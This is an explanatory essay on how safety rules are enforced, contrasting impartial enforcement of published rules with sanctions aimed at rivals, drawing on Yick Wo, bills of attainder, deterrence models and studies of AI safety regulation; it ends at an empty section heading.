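# Enforcing safety rules: equal application of published rules compared with sanctions on named rivals

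## What it means to enforce a rule impersonally or against a rival

A safety regime is a set of rules, monitoring and penalties meant to keep several actors from creating a shared danger. Examples include city fire codes, arms-control treaties, ship and aircraft inspections, and the rules governments have begun to write for companies building advanced AI. Those who enforce a regime can penalise anyone who breaks a published rule, or they can target particular actors, often their own competitors. This choice affects how well the regime deters rule-breaking and whether its strongest member, who may have helped write the rules, has to obey them.

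In the 1880s, nine-tenths of San Francisco's houses were wooden, and about 320 laundries operated among them with stoves and heated irons, according to the record in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886). Suppose a laundry owner saves money by leaving a drying stove unattended at night. The owner keeps the whole saving, but a fire would also burn the neighbours' houses. Every owner has the same temptation, and being careful doesn't protect an owner from a careless neighbour, so all of them may take the risk even though each would prefer that nobody did. A rule against unattended stoves, enforced with inspections and fines, changes the owners' incentives. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) bases its advice on regulating the most capable AI systems on a similar assumption, that developers' incentives do not match the public interest.

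Enforcement is impersonal when the same conduct brings the same expected penalty, whoever the actor is. The expected penalty depends on the chance of an inspection and the chance that a penalty follows, as well as the size of the fine, so enforcement is not impersonal if two owners face identical fines but the inspector only ever visits one of them. A rival-targeted sanction is a penalty that an enforcer imposes on an actor because the two compete, whether or not the target broke a rule. To tell the two apart, one can ask whether the penalty would change if a different actor had done the same thing. Outsiders seldom see how a different actor would have been treated, which is one reason people argue so much about enforcers' motives. People are most suspicious of the leading actor, the member of a regime with the most capability or power, because that member is often its main enforcer as well.

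### Conduct, publication and rivalry

People who complain about selective enforcement tend to conflate three questions: whether the enforcer chose the target for its conduct or its identity, whether the target could have read the criteria beforehand, and whether the enforcer competes with the target.

Blacklists, which exist in both shipping and aviation, can apply a general rule even though they name companies. For example, a port authority might publish a formula that assigns points for each defect inspectors find on a company's ships over three years, and then name every company above a threshold. Any company can work out its own score and knows how to lower it.

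A food inspector with no stake in any restaurant might close kitchens according to a checklist that nobody outside the office has seen. The closures depend on conduct, and no competitor is behind them, but cooks cannot follow a checklist they cannot read. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016), laws set requirements for citizens and instruct officials what to do when citizens fall short. A secret law can serve only the second purpose. Keeping inspection dates secret does not create this problem, because an owner who knows the standard but not the date has reason to meet the standard all year.

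A published rule can still target people for who they are rather than what they do. A city could announce a year ahead that laundries belonging to one family must close, and the family could not prevent this by changing how it ran them. A sanction can also be impersonal even when the enforcer competes with the target. Suppose the largest shipping line sits on a port's safety board and votes to fine a smaller line for overloading, under a rule that it follows itself and would apply just as readily to a line that shared none of its customers. The large line profits from the fine, and people will be suspicious, but the smaller line could have avoided the fine by loading less.

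A rule can be neutral in its text and still be enforced against one group, as happened in the laundry case. An 1880 San Francisco ordinance made it a crime to run a laundry without the consent of the city's board of supervisors, unless the building was brick or stone. The text didn't mention nationality, and fire safety was a plausible reason for it. Chinese subjects ran about 240 of the city's 320 laundries, and about 310 of the 320 were in wooden buildings. Yick Wo had run a laundry on the same premises for 22 years and had a licence from the fire wardens, who had found that his stoves and drying equipment didn't endanger surrounding property. The supervisors still refused him consent, along with some 200 other Chinese owners. They granted all but one of the petitions from owners who were not Chinese, and about 80 of those owners' laundries continued to operate in wooden buildings.

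The Court in *Yick Wo* could find no reason for the difference except hostility to the owners' race and nationality, and ordered his release. The city had published the ordinance but no criteria for granting consent. The justices called the supervisors' power "naked and arbitrary", since an owner could meet every reasonable safety condition and still have no claim to a permit. The role of rivalry is less clear. Nothing in the case depended on whether a supervisor owned a laundry, but the petition alleged that the untouched laundries gained trade and profits as a result. Judge Sawyer, who heard a companion case in a lower federal court, thought the ordinance tended to hand the business to large firms with white capital. An enforcer may therefore act on somebody else's rivalry. The Court had earlier upheld a different San Francisco fire precaution, which banned washing and ironing in public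 laundries between ten at night and six in the morning within set limits of the city. It covered every laundry inside those limits, and an owner could comply without anybody's goodwill.

A norm can also be more or less fully published. A fully published norm is a rule stated in advance and open to all, from which an actor can tell whether its conduct is permissible. Schuett and colleagues contrast high-level principles, such as that AI systems should be safe and secure, with specific rules, such as that developers must test models for dangerous capabilities by a set protocol. Rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Because the risks are poorly understood and many safety practices are new, Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, under close oversight, and moving towards rules over time. This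 may well be right for safety, but it makes impersonal enforcement harder. If the norm is only "be safe", an official has to decide what it requires of each company, and two companies that did the same thing can get different answers.

### Generality in law

Legal theorists call the demand for impersonal rules generality. In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek (1944) argued that government should act by rules "fixed and announced beforehand", and likened the alternative to ordering drivers where to go instead of giving them a highway code. He thought building regulations and factory laws met this standard so long as nobody used them to favour or harm particular people. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller later made generality one of eight requirements for governing by rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the others as requiring that rules be public, prospective, coherent, clear,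 stable and practicable, and that officials follow the rules they have declared, which Fuller called congruence. Gowder, in *The Rule of Law and Equality*, also separates publicity from generality, and applies generality to officials' discretion under the rules as well as to the text. By that definition, the San Francisco supervisors violated generality in how they handled the petitions, however the ordinance was worded.

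Hayek went further and argued that a lawmaker can be impartial only while unable to foresee which people a rule will help or hurt. Few safety regimes could meet that standard. Where only four companies or five states are capable of the dangerous activity, the drafters know whom the rule will affect. Hayek acknowledged that the line between impartial and partial lawmaking becomes less clear as a law's foreseeable short-run effects grow. A weaker standard is workable for small groups: the rule should describe conduct and apply to any newcomer who takes it up. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI came close to meeting it. Its reporting requirements, as Schuett and colleagues describe them, covered systems more advanced than any that existed at the time, so they did not yet apply to any company, though it was easy to guess which companies would be first.

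American law enforces generality through its ban on bills of attainder, laws by which a legislature punishes particular people without a trial. The U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *United States v. Brown* (1965) that English parliaments of the sixteenth to eighteenth centuries often used them against people who had threatened the government. The sentence was death, and related bills imposed banishment or loss of the vote. During the Revolution all thirteen American states passed laws against supporters of the Crown, many of them of this kind. Much of the objection to such laws concerned their use against political rivals. Justice Iredell observed that attainders "have marked all the vicissitudes of party triumph", and Alexander Hamilton warned that a legislature free to disfranchise citizens by general descriptions could soon confine the vote to a few partisans. Hamilton's warning also applies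 to safety rules, because a carefully written description can single out a rival without naming it.

The 1959 statute in *Brown* identified its targets by description, making it a crime for anyone who belonged to the Communist Party, or had belonged within the past five years, to sit on a union's executive board. Congress wanted to prevent political strikes. Archie Brown, a San Francisco longshoreman and an open Communist, won election to his local's board three years running and received a six-month sentence, although prosecutors neither alleged nor proved that he had ever proposed such a strike. The Court struck the statute down by five votes to four. The majority held that Congress could bar people who commit certain acts or have certain characteristics, but had to leave courts and juries to decide who those people were. It also rejected the defence that the law merely prevented future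 harm, reasoning that prison also serves to prevent harm and is still punishment. The same reply could be made to an enforcer who calls a sanction on a rival purely preventive.

A Heritage Foundation essay on the attainder clause explains that Congress may still legislate about particulars, and that a law counts as an attainder only if it inflicts punishment. The clause applies to Congress and the state legislatures, so a group of companies or countries that polices itself has no such protection unless its members write one into the group's rules.

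### Naming an actor for what it did

Conduct-based targeting means concentrating enforcement on particular actors because of what they did, and ending it when they comply. It falls between impersonal enforcement and the rival-targeted sanction. The enforcer names someone, but would have named anyone else with the same record. The port's blacklist works this way if a company is removed once its ships are sound.

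The majority in *Brown* drew a similar distinction when it discussed a 1950 statute that also affected the Communist Party. That law let a board order an organisation to register as Communist-controlled, after a hearing, on evidence, and subject to court review. The board ordered the Party to register. The Court had upheld the law because Congress had described activities instead of naming the Party, and because the Party could obtain relief by giving up those activities.

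However, giving the target a way to escape a penalty does not by itself make the penalty impersonal. Many attainders of the Revolution let their targets escape by swearing allegiance to the new government, and the majority declined to require that an attainder be inescapable. A safety regime must lift the penalty when the actor stops the dangerous conduct. If the actor has to leave the market or change political sides instead, the penalty is tied to the rivalry, even if safety is the only stated reason.

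Justice White, writing for the four dissenters, doubted that anyone could draw the line cleanly. Congress had long barred partners and employees of underwriting firms from serving as bank directors, and New York had barred convicted felons from practising medicine. Some underwriters would never abuse a seat on a bank's board, and some felons had reformed, so these accepted laws also restricted individuals because of their group. The majority answered that the banking rule rested on a temptation that any person in both positions would feel. White replied that the same was true of a union officer who was also a Party member, and his reply has force. Nearly every rule relies on some proxy for the danger, but rules can differ in how closely the proxy tracks the danger and who checks that it does. A company's record of violations tracks it fairly well, while its nationality usually does not. An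 enforcer who competes with the company is poorly placed to judge whether a proxy is sound.

### When an actor is effectively bound

A rule effectively binds an actor when the expected penalty for breaking it outweighs the gain. An actor can be formally covered by a rule and still escape that penalty in several ways. A treaty on dangerous cargo might exempt naval vessels, and so leave out many of the strongest states' ships. A factory law might cover every plant in a country whose inspectors lack the authority or the courage to enter the largest one. Or inspectors might find and publish serious defects in a major shipping line's vessels, but the ports that would have to turn the ships away might do nothing because they depend on the line's trade.

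Immunity of that last sort is hard to spot on paper because the text is general and the inspection is honest. The legal principle at stake is Fuller's congruence. A. V. Dicey, the Victorian constitutional lawyer, boasted that in England every man, whatever his rank, answered to the ordinary law in the ordinary courts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry qualifies this: officials often need extra powers and should carry extra restrictions, so identical treatment is the wrong test. By the same reasoning, special provisions for a leading actor do not show that it has escaped the rules, and it may even have heavier duties than everyone else. The test is whether anything happens when it neglects those duties. Inside a state, a court can overrule the officials who apply a law, as Yick Wo's release showed. A regime among rival states often has no authority above its strongest member, so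 any penalty must come from weaker members, who will suffer for imposing it.

Even perfect impersonal enforcement does not guarantee that a rule effectively binds the leading actor. The San Francisco ordinance allowed fines of up to $1,000, which could ruin a one-room laundry but be a minor expense for a company that ran fifty. Both would face the same expected penalty for the same conduct, but only the small laundry would have a strong reason to obey. A sanction aimed at a rival can fail in the opposite way. The rival may suffer a very heavy penalty and still have no reason to keep the rule, because the penalty will come whether it complies or not. Deterrence depends on the difference between the expected penalties for breaking a rule and for keeping it, called the deterrence margin, which is close to zero for that rival.

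## Deterrence theory: how compliance changes when penalties depend on who the actor is

An actor deciding whether to break a rule compares two outcomes. If it breaks the rule, it gains an amount g and pays a penalty F with probability p. If it keeps the rule, it gains nothing extra and may still have to pay, because inspectors and courts make mistakes or because the enforcer wants it to suffer. A penalty on an actor that complied is a false sanction, and its probability is e. An actor that cares only about average results expects g − pF from violating and −eF from complying, so it complies when

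(p − e) × F > g

The left-hand side is the deterrence margin. In a 1986 article, the economist I. P. L. Png analysed how mistakes by courts weaken incentives. Letting ten more violators in every hundred go free reduces the margin by a tenth of F, and penalising ten more innocent actors in every hundred reduces it by the same amount.

### Why a heavily punished rival may still violate

Suppose breaking a rule is worth 10 and the penalty is 40. The table compares an ordinary actor under impersonal enforcement with a rival the enforcer dislikes and an actor it favours.

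| Actor | Chance of penalty if it violates | Chance of penalty if it complies | Deterrence margin | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actor | 0.40 | 0.05 | 14 | Complies |
| Disfavoured rival | 0.60 | 0.50 | 4 | Violates |
| Favoured actor | 0.05 | 0 | 2 | Violates |

The rival's expected penalty for violating is 24, compared with 16 for an ordinary violator, yet it still violates. Its expected loss is 20 if it complies but only 14 if it violates, because the gain of 10 offsets part of the penalty. With these stakes, an actor complies only if violating raises its chance of being sanctioned by more than 25 percentage points. If the rival's chance of a false sanction reached 75 per cent, even certain punishment of its violations wouldn't deter it.

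A larger fine could restore the margin only if it exceeded 100. A rival that complied would then expect to lose at least 50, five times what the violation is worth, and might do better to leave the business. Its departure would remove one source of danger, much as prison keeps an offender off the street. The public policy scholar Mark Kleiman (2005), in *When Brute Force Fails*, distinguishes this effect, incapacitation, from deterrence. Incapacitation does not change the conduct of the actors that remain.

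An enforcer that watches its rival closely can deter it well, provided it leaves the rival alone when it behaves. If the enforcer caught the rival's violations 60 per cent of the time but penalised it wrongly only 5 per cent of the time, the rival's margin would be 22 and it would comply. Harshness towards the rival therefore does not cause the failure. The problem with the enforcer's bias is then that the favoured actor has almost nothing to fear.

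Deterrence can also work when some sanctions are false. Suppose a court accepts weaker evidence, which raises the share of violators it penalises from 40 to 55 per cent and the share of compliant actors it penalises from 5 to 10 per cent. The margin rises from 14 to 18. But if nine in ten actors comply, the share the court treats wrongly also rises, from 10.5 to 13.5 per cent. *Deterrence vs Judicial Error* similarly argues that the common law's standard of proof does not minimise mistakes but may give people the strongest incentive to behave well. The higher standard in civil-law countries may reflect a compromise between incentives and accuracy.

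### When violators outnumber penalties

In the examples above, an actor's chance of a penalty did not depend on what others did, but it does when the enforcer can impose only a few penalties. Suppose ten shipping lines can each gain 10 by overloading their ships. The port can see who is overloading but has the staff to impose only one penalty a year, of 30, and it picks which violator to penalize at random.

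If all ten lines comply, a line that overloads on its own will lose 30 to gain 10, so none overloads. If all ten overload, each has a one-in-ten chance of the penalty, an expected loss of 3, so none has a reason to stop. Both situations are equilibria, meaning that no line can do better by changing only its own conduct. The tipping point is three violators, when each expects to lose the 10 it gains. The port may end up with ten violators even though it treats every line alike. Kleiman likens offenders in this position to prey animals that are safer in a herd, and concludes that spreading enforcement evenly will fail wherever violations are common.

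In *The dynamics of deterrence*, Kleiman and Kilmer (2009) studied how an enforcer can tip such a system from the bad equilibrium to the good one. If the port could impose four penalties, each line would expect to lose 12 even if all ten overloaded, so all ten would stop. The port would then have nobody to penalise and could go back to a capacity of one. The lines would still comply, because a lone violator would face the full 30. A larger threat therefore leads to less punishment, and it need only be temporary. In a blog post that year, *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*, Kleiman added that an enforcer with no extra capacity can get the same result by "dynamic concentration", in which it focuses on a few offenders until they comply and then moves the freed capacity to the next few.

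The port can do this by publishing a ranked list of the ten lines and promising to penalise the highest-ranked violator. Line 1 will certainly pay 30 if it overloads, whatever the others do, so it complies. Line 2 can predict this and knows that it would then be the highest-ranked violator if it overloaded, so it complies too. The same reasoning applies to each line down to line 10, so the port can deter all ten with a single penalty that it never has to impose.

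Chassang, Del Carpio and Kapon (2020), in *Making the Most of Limited Government Capacity*, proved a general version of this for a tax authority that can audit only some of the people who owe it money. The authority offers everyone the same settlement and audits only those who refuse, who must then pay the full debt. If the debt is 100 and the authority can audit one person in five, random audits allow many equilibria, with settlements anywhere from 20 to 100. If the authority announces its audit order in advance, everyone accepts any settlement below 100, even if it can audit only one person.

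A published order treats identical actors differently, which seems to violate impersonal enforcement. Chassang and colleagues defend it by arguing that everyone who complies gets the same treatment. In the port, once all ten lines comply, a line that overloads alone faces the full 30 and a line that complies pays nothing, so all ten have a deterrence margin of 30. Their rank matters only when several lines violate at once.

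The argument fails if the port does not release a line that complies. Suppose line 10 controls the port authority, puts its main competitor first on the list and has the port penalise that competitor every year regardless of its conduct. The competitor's margin is zero, so it overloads. The other nine lines also overload, because the port has used its only penalty on the competitor. The same list produces no violators if the port releases lines that comply, and ten if it does not.

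An enforcer can also choose targets by ranking conduct instead of naming actors. Lemos and Stein (2010) recommend concentrating on the most serious violations, which they expect to set off a "cascaded retreat". If the port penalises only the most overloaded line, every line has a reason to carry a little less than the worst offender. As each one cuts back, the load that makes a line the worst offender falls, in principle until no line is overloaded. Any line can see where it ranks and move down the ranking by carrying less. This conduct-based targeting leaves the enforcer less room for favouritism than a list of names does, provided the enforcer cannot manipulate the measure of seriousness.

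### Unequal incentives for identical actors

The logic of the priority list also applies to rewards. In 2004, the economist Eyal Winter showed that an employer may need to pay identical workers different amounts for identical work. Suppose a project always succeeds if both of its workers make an effort, half the time if only one does, and a quarter of the time if neither does. Effort costs each worker 1, and the employer pays bonuses only if the project succeeds.

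If effort costs each worker 1, a bonus of 4 is just enough to make the first worker try even if the second shirks, because effort then raises the chance of success by 25 percentage points. The second worker knows this and will try for a bonus of 2. If the employer splits the same total of 6 evenly, a worker who expects the other to shirk gains only 0.75 from trying, so both may shirk. Winter traced the result to increasing returns, where one worker's effort achieves more if the other also tries.

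People may tolerate this sort of inequality better than expected. *Exploring the Effects of Unequal and Secretive Pay* tested Winter's game in a laboratory and found that unequal pay did not reduce effort and helped participants coordinate as they gained experience.

Penalties have an advantage over bonuses here. If the enforcer's list works, nobody is penalised and the inequality remains hypothetical, whereas the employer actually pays one worker twice as much as the other. Chassang and colleagues make the same distinction, considering unequal treatment of people who refuse to comply much more acceptable than charging two equally compliant taxpayers different amounts.

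### The leading actor's place on the list

A leading actor with influence over a priority list would presumably ask to be last. Last place would give it no protection if every actor above it always complied. In practice, some actors fail to comply because they are short of money or haven't heard of the rule, and each failure uses up a penalty, leaving fewer for actors lower on the list.

Chassang and colleagues also considered the case where each person has a fixed chance of being unable to settle. In a large population, people near the top of the list still settle if they can, and everyone below a cut-off refuses. The cut-off is the share of people the authority can audit divided by the share who cannot settle. An authority that can audit 10 per cent of people, when 20 per cent cannot settle, can deter only the top half of its list.

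The same thing happens in the port. Suppose each line has a 15 per cent chance of being unable to comply. The eighth line is penalised for overloading only if the seven lines above it all comply, which happens 32 per cent of the time. Its expected loss is 9.6, slightly less than the 10 it gains by overloading. The first seven lines therefore comply when they can, and the last three overload. If the chance of being unable to comply were only 10 per cent, even the tenth line would expect to lose 11.6 by overloading, so it would comply when it could.

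If the leading actor were ranked first for the penalty, it would face the penalty whatever anyone else did. The danger is that it might defy both the rule and the penalty. If the port then kept its only sanction on that actor year after year, the nine shipping lines ranked below it could overload without being penalized.

Chassang and colleagues' formula for ranking unlike agents aims to maximise revenue. It ranks an agent higher the more it can pay, the more likely it is to be able to comply, and the less it costs to audit. A leading actor usually has a lot at stake and is able to comply, but it may also be the hardest to audit, so the formula does not settle how high to rank it. A safety regulator should probably count the harm an actor could do instead of the revenue it could pay, which would often move the leading actor up.

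Complying under a priority list also takes a lot of reasoning. The tenth actor on the list complies only if it trusts the ninth to comply, which depends on the ninth trusting the eighth, and so on. Chassang and colleagues tested this with paid online participants in groups of ten. Each participant owed 100 points and could settle for 80 at the start of a thirty-second round, or for up to 92 by the end. In each round, two of the ten could not settle, and at most two could be audited. In theory, if participants knew the audit order, almost everyone who could settle should have done so.

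Among those able to settle, 48 per cent did so under random audits and 54 per cent when they knew their rank. The figure rose to 60 per cent when they could also see how much of their group had settled, and to 67 per cent when they could also see their current place in the queue, with those who had settled removed. Ranking people helped much less than the theory predicts, and telling them plainly that they were next helped more than the ranking alone. Under random audits, most groups ended up with some people settling and others not, whereas the theory predicts that either everyone or nobody in a group will settle.

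### Inspecting some actors more than others

A priority order frees capacity only if the enforcer can easily see who has complied. A tax authority can see when a taxpayer has settled, because it receives the payment. For many safety rules, an inspector has to visit to check compliance, and the visit takes as long whether or not the actor has complied.

Lando and Shavell (2002) showed in *The Advantage of Focusing Law Enforcement Effort* that uneven enforcement can still be worthwhile in such cases. In their example, a false tax deduction is worth $100, the penalty is $1,000, and the tax office has enough staff to audit 6 per cent of returns. If it audits everyone at the same rate, the expected penalty is $60 and everyone cheats. If it announces that it will audit 12 per cent of people whose surnames begin with A to M, and nobody else, those people face an expected penalty of $120 and stop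 cheating. The rest cheat, as they would have under uniform audits.

In the full model, people differ in how much they gain from an offence. Each police officer does the most good at a particular level of enforcement, for example where offenders have a 30 per cent chance of being caught. A force too small to achieve 30 per cent across a whole city should achieve it in as large an area as it can and leave the rest unpoliced. A larger force should cover the whole city, though possibly still at two different levels. Lando and Shavell's case for concentration requires that people know where enforcement is concentrated and that it is hard for them to move out of the target group. If the city can keep hiring officers at the same cost, concentration has no advantage, because any level of enforcement worth having in one district is worth having in all of them.

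The argument justifies concentrating enforcement on one group but gives no reason to choose a particular group. Auditing N to Z would deter just as many people. An enforcer could use the argument to justify leaving its friends alone, and its calculations would be correct, but choosing the group by public lottery would work equally well. The model also treats total harm as the sum of the harm from each violation, which suits tax fraud better than a shared danger. Suppose each careless laundry has an independent 50 per cent chance of starting a fire that destroys the district. Cutting the number of careless laundries from ten to five would lower the chance of such a fire only from 99.9 to 97 per cent.

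A regulator can instead base inspections on an actor's record. Winston Harrington proposed such a model in 1988 to explain a puzzle about the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency. As *Regulatory dealing revisiting the Harrington paradox* describes it, the agency rarely pursues the violations it finds, and the expected penalties are small compared with the cost of complying, yet firms comply much of the time. In Harrington's model, the regulator inspects one group of firms lightly and watches another closely. A firm that commits a violation moves into the closely watched group and returns to the other group after keeping a clean record.

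Suppose that complying costs 10 a year and the law caps the fine at 8, so no firm would comply if it faced only one inspection. Inspectors visit watched firms every year and other firms once in ten years on average. A firm caught violating in the lightly inspected group pays no fine but moves to the watched group. If it violates there, it pays 8 and faces the same choice the next year. If it complies, it spends 10 once, returns to the lightly inspected group, and can expect to violate for about ten years before it is caught again. A patient firm complies when watched, because leaving the watched group is worth far more than the extra 2. It will comply only about one year in eleven, but the regulator could raise that to one year in two by requiring ten years of compliance before release.

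*Regulatory dealing* offers a different explanation for the agency's leniency. A regulator may tolerate a firm's violations in some settings in return for better compliance in others. Tolerance may therefore be part of a sensible strategy rather than a sign that the regulator is weak or captured. This strategy could still favour leading actors, because a company with fifty plants has many more concessions to trade than a company with one.

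### When nobody knows who did it

Enforcers do not always know who broke the rule, and some groups have no outside enforcer. If members of such a group deal with each other repeatedly, they can still discipline a violator by treating that member differently later.

In 1984, the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter modelled a cartel whose members agree to limit output but can observe only the market price. The members cannot tell whether a low price means that somebody cheated or that demand was weak, so they all increase output for a fixed period whenever the price falls below a trigger. The threat of this price war deters them from cheating. Price wars still break out occasionally because demand is sometimes weak. The members have to go through with them even though they know that nobody cheated, because cheating would otherwise be profitable.

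Suppose that the ten shipping lines share a harbour and each can save 10 a month by dumping waste. Storms foul the water in 10 per cent of months, and dumping by a single line raises the chance of foul water to 50 per cent. If the port closes for a few days whenever the water is foul, and each closure costs every line 30, the deterrence margin is 0.40 × 30 = 12. This exceeds the 10 saved by dumping, so nobody dumps. Each line still loses an average of 3 a month to closures after storms. The port treats all the lines alike, and every penalty it imposes is a false sanction because no line has dumped. If the port could trace waste to the right line 40 per cent of the time and never blamed the wrong one, a fine of 30 on the culprit would produce the same margin at no cost to lines that comply.

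Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin showed in 1994 that players can sustain cooperation even with noisy evidence, provided the evidence distinguishes one player's violation from another's. If players are patient and some technical conditions hold, they can come very close to the results of full cooperation. They do so by shifting future benefits from the likely violator to the others, so the group as a whole loses little. Naming a culprit is valuable because it lets the group avoid a punishment that hurts everyone. This works only if the evidence determines who is blamed, since a member who is always blamed has no reason to comply.

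### Competitors as enforcers

Competitors are often well placed to notice violations because they understand the technology, hire one another's staff and lose customers to anyone who skimps on safety. They also profit when a rival is fined.

In the 1980s, the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman analysed how a firm can gain by raising its rivals' costs. It can gain as soon as those rivals raise prices or sell less, whereas a firm that cuts prices to drive out competitors loses money first and may never recover it. Suppose a safety standard adds 1 per unit to a leading firm's costs and 5 to those of its smaller rivals, and the market price rises by 3. The leading firm earns 2 more on every unit it sells, even though it obeys the rule and inspectors apply it to everyone equally. A leading firm's support for a strict rule is therefore weak evidence that the rule improves safety, though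 the rule may well do so.

Private antitrust suits give competitors a more direct role, since companies can sue over violations that harm them. In a 2008 model by Preston McAfee, Hugo Mialon and Sue Mialon, a private firm is more likely than the government to know about a violation, but also more likely to sue for strategic reasons that hurt consumers. Allowing private suits alongside public enforcement always improves welfare in the model if the court is accurate enough. With a less accurate court, it helps only if the government is bad enough at litigation.

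Whether competitors' suits strengthen deterrence depends on the court's accuracy. In the earlier example, a firm gains 10 by violating and the penalty is 40. If a public agency on its own penalises 30 per cent of violators and 2 per cent of compliant firms, the deterrence margin is 11.2. Suppose competitors' suits raise the share of violators penalised to 55 per cent. If an accurate court rejects most baseless claims, so that only 5 per cent of compliant firms pay, the margin rises to 20. If a poor court penalises 35 per cent of compliant firms, the margin falls to 8 and firms start to violate, even though there are more penalties than before. A safety regime can therefore benefit from competitors' information if somebody else decides whether a violation took place.

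### Rules that cover only one class of firm

An enforcer may also treat actors unequally by writing a rule that covers only one class of firm. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this with two kinds of AI company. A generalist builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as healthcare. Each can pay to make the product safer, with the specialist building on the generalist's safety level. They share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product. The regulator can set a minimum safety level for either company or both.

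In the simplest version, safety is the only attribute. A safety level of β earns revenue of β, and raising safety by some amount costs the square of that amount. If the companies split revenue equally and face no regulation, the generalist raises safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.50. Each makes a profit of 0.1875.

Now suppose that the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, slightly below the level the market already provides. The generalist stops investing in safety, because the specialist has to meet the floor regardless. The specialist has to make the whole investment itself, at a cost of 0.2401 out of its revenue of 0.245, and barely breaks even. The generalist's profit rises to 0.245, and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49. By the same formulas, any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 leads the generalist to stop investing, and lower floors in this range reduce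 safety more. A floor of 0.38 reduces it from 0.50 to 0.38.

Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor on the specialist backfires whenever costs are quadratic and both companies would invest in safety and performance without regulation. In their simulations, letting the companies bargain over the revenue split did not prevent this. Weak floors on both companies can also backfire if they fall mainly on the specialist, but a floor on the generalist alone never does.

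The model assumes that companies always meet the floor if they stay in the market, so it leaves out the detection problems discussed above. It also assumes that a specialist can make up for whatever safety the generalist left out, though Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that adapting an AI system can sometimes weaken its safety. Where specialists cannot fix the gaps, a rule that exempts the generalist could be worse than the model suggests.

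Strong floors on both companies have the opposite effect. With a floor of 0.50 for the generalist and 1 for the specialist, Laufer and colleagues calculate that safety doubles to 1 and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. The companies could agree to invest this much without a regulator, but the specialist moves last and would gain by cutting back, so the generalist would not invest the extra amount. With both floors in place, the generalist earns slightly more than the 0.245 it made under the weak rule that covered only its customer, and the specialist does far better than break even.

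## Theory of the leading actor: when it gains from being bound

A leading actor that helps write a regime's rules could exempt itself from them. In *A Theory of Equality Before the Law*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2020) asked when it would choose not to. In their repeated game, a powerful group decides how far the penalties it uses on others should also apply to itself. They write about the legal history of whole societies, but "effort" in their game can be any conduct that burdens the actor but benefits everybody, such as the care a shipping line takes not to pollute a shared harbour.

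### A leader that chooses its own exposure

A share α of a large population belongs to the elite. In each round every elite member makes an effort y and everyone else makes an effort x, at a cost equal to the effort. The functions f_E and f_N convert these efforts into benefits, and each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before. Everybody enjoys the same total benefit,

B = (1 − α) f_N(x) + α f_E(y)

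so an elite member ends the round with B − y and an ordinary member with B − x.

Anyone who shirks, including a member of the elite, loses the benefits of other people's cooperation from the next round on. The state can also impose a penalty of g on ordinary members who shirk, but only ρg on elite members (g here is not the gain from a violation, as it was in the previous section). If ρ is 0, the elite is above the law, and if ρ is 1, it faces the same penalty as everyone else.

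The last ingredient is δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much people value the next round compared with this one. Averaged over all rounds, an ordinary member who keeps cooperating gets B − x. One who shirks gets (1 − δ)B − g, because the benefits last only for the current round while the penalties continue. Ordinary members therefore cooperate as long as

x ≤ δB + g

and elite members cooperate as long as

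y ≤ δB + ρg

Acemoglu and Wolitzky look for the x, y and ρ that suit the elite best. The elite always wants ordinary members to work as hard as their constraint allows, since their effort is no burden to it. Its own effort is a burden, but it also raises B. Ordinary members then have more to lose from being shut out, so the elite can hold them to a higher x, which raises B again. The elite as a group may want these gains, but an exempt elite member will never put in more than δB. By choosing a ρ above zero, the elite makes its promise of greater effort believable.

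In equilibrium nobody shirks, so the state never has to carry out the threat. Acemoglu and Wolitzky add a tiny cost to raising ρ, because otherwise an elite could accept full legal equality even when it had no effect.

### A worked example

Suppose effort produces a benefit of twice its square root for both groups, up to a cap far above the values used here. Half the population is elite (α = 0.5), and people value the next round a quarter as much as this one (δ = 0.25). With no penalties, everyone makes an effort of 0.25 and gets a payoff of 0.75. The table shows what happens when the state can impose a mild or a harsh penalty.

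| Penalty g | Elite's exposure ρ | Elite effort | Others' effort | Elite payoff | Others' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 (exempt) | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.874 | 0.774 |
| 0.1 | 0.68 (elite's optimum) | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.881 | 0.849 |
| 0.1 | 1 (full equality) | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.880 | 0.880 |
| 1 | 0 (exempt, elite's optimum) | 0.31 | 1.44 | 1.446 | 0.318 |
| 1 | 1 (full equality) | 1.64 | 1.64 | 0.921 | 0.921 |

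When the penalty is mild, an elite exempt from it cannot sustain an effort above 0.29. At that level, one more unit of effort would lower the elite's payoff by 1 and directly add back only 0.93. The amount added back rises to 1.16 once ordinary members respond by working harder. The elite therefore wants to work more than it can credibly promise, so it accepts about two-thirds of the penalty that others face.

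However, the elite gains less than 1 per cent from binding itself, while the others gain almost 14 per cent if the elite moves from exemption to full equality. A leader in this position is close to indifferent, so a small disadvantage that the model leaves out could easily change its decision.

When the penalty is harsh, the elite strongly prefers to be exempt. Fear already makes ordinary members work hard, so any further effort from them adds little. The elite could sustain an effort of 0.44 without any penalty but chooses 0.31, so it doesn't need a way to promise more. Full equality at this penalty also pushes everyone's effort above the efficient level of 1. Even if everyone, including the elite, made an effort of exactly 1, the elite's payoff would be only 1, compared with 1.45 if it is exempt.

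With these numbers, the elite chooses full equality if g is below about 0.08, partial equality if g is between 0.08 and 0.30, and exemption above that. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove the general result that the elite exposes itself less to penalties when harsher ones are available against others. Coercion can substitute for the promise of future cooperation, and vice versa.

In a safety regime, then, giving the leading actor stronger sanctions to use on others may make it less willing to accept them itself. A weak enforcer also has drawbacks, since ordinary members in the example do slightly better under an exempt elite with mild penalties than with no penalties (0.774 against 0.75). They do far worse when penalties are harsh.

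### Other reasons for a leader to bind itself

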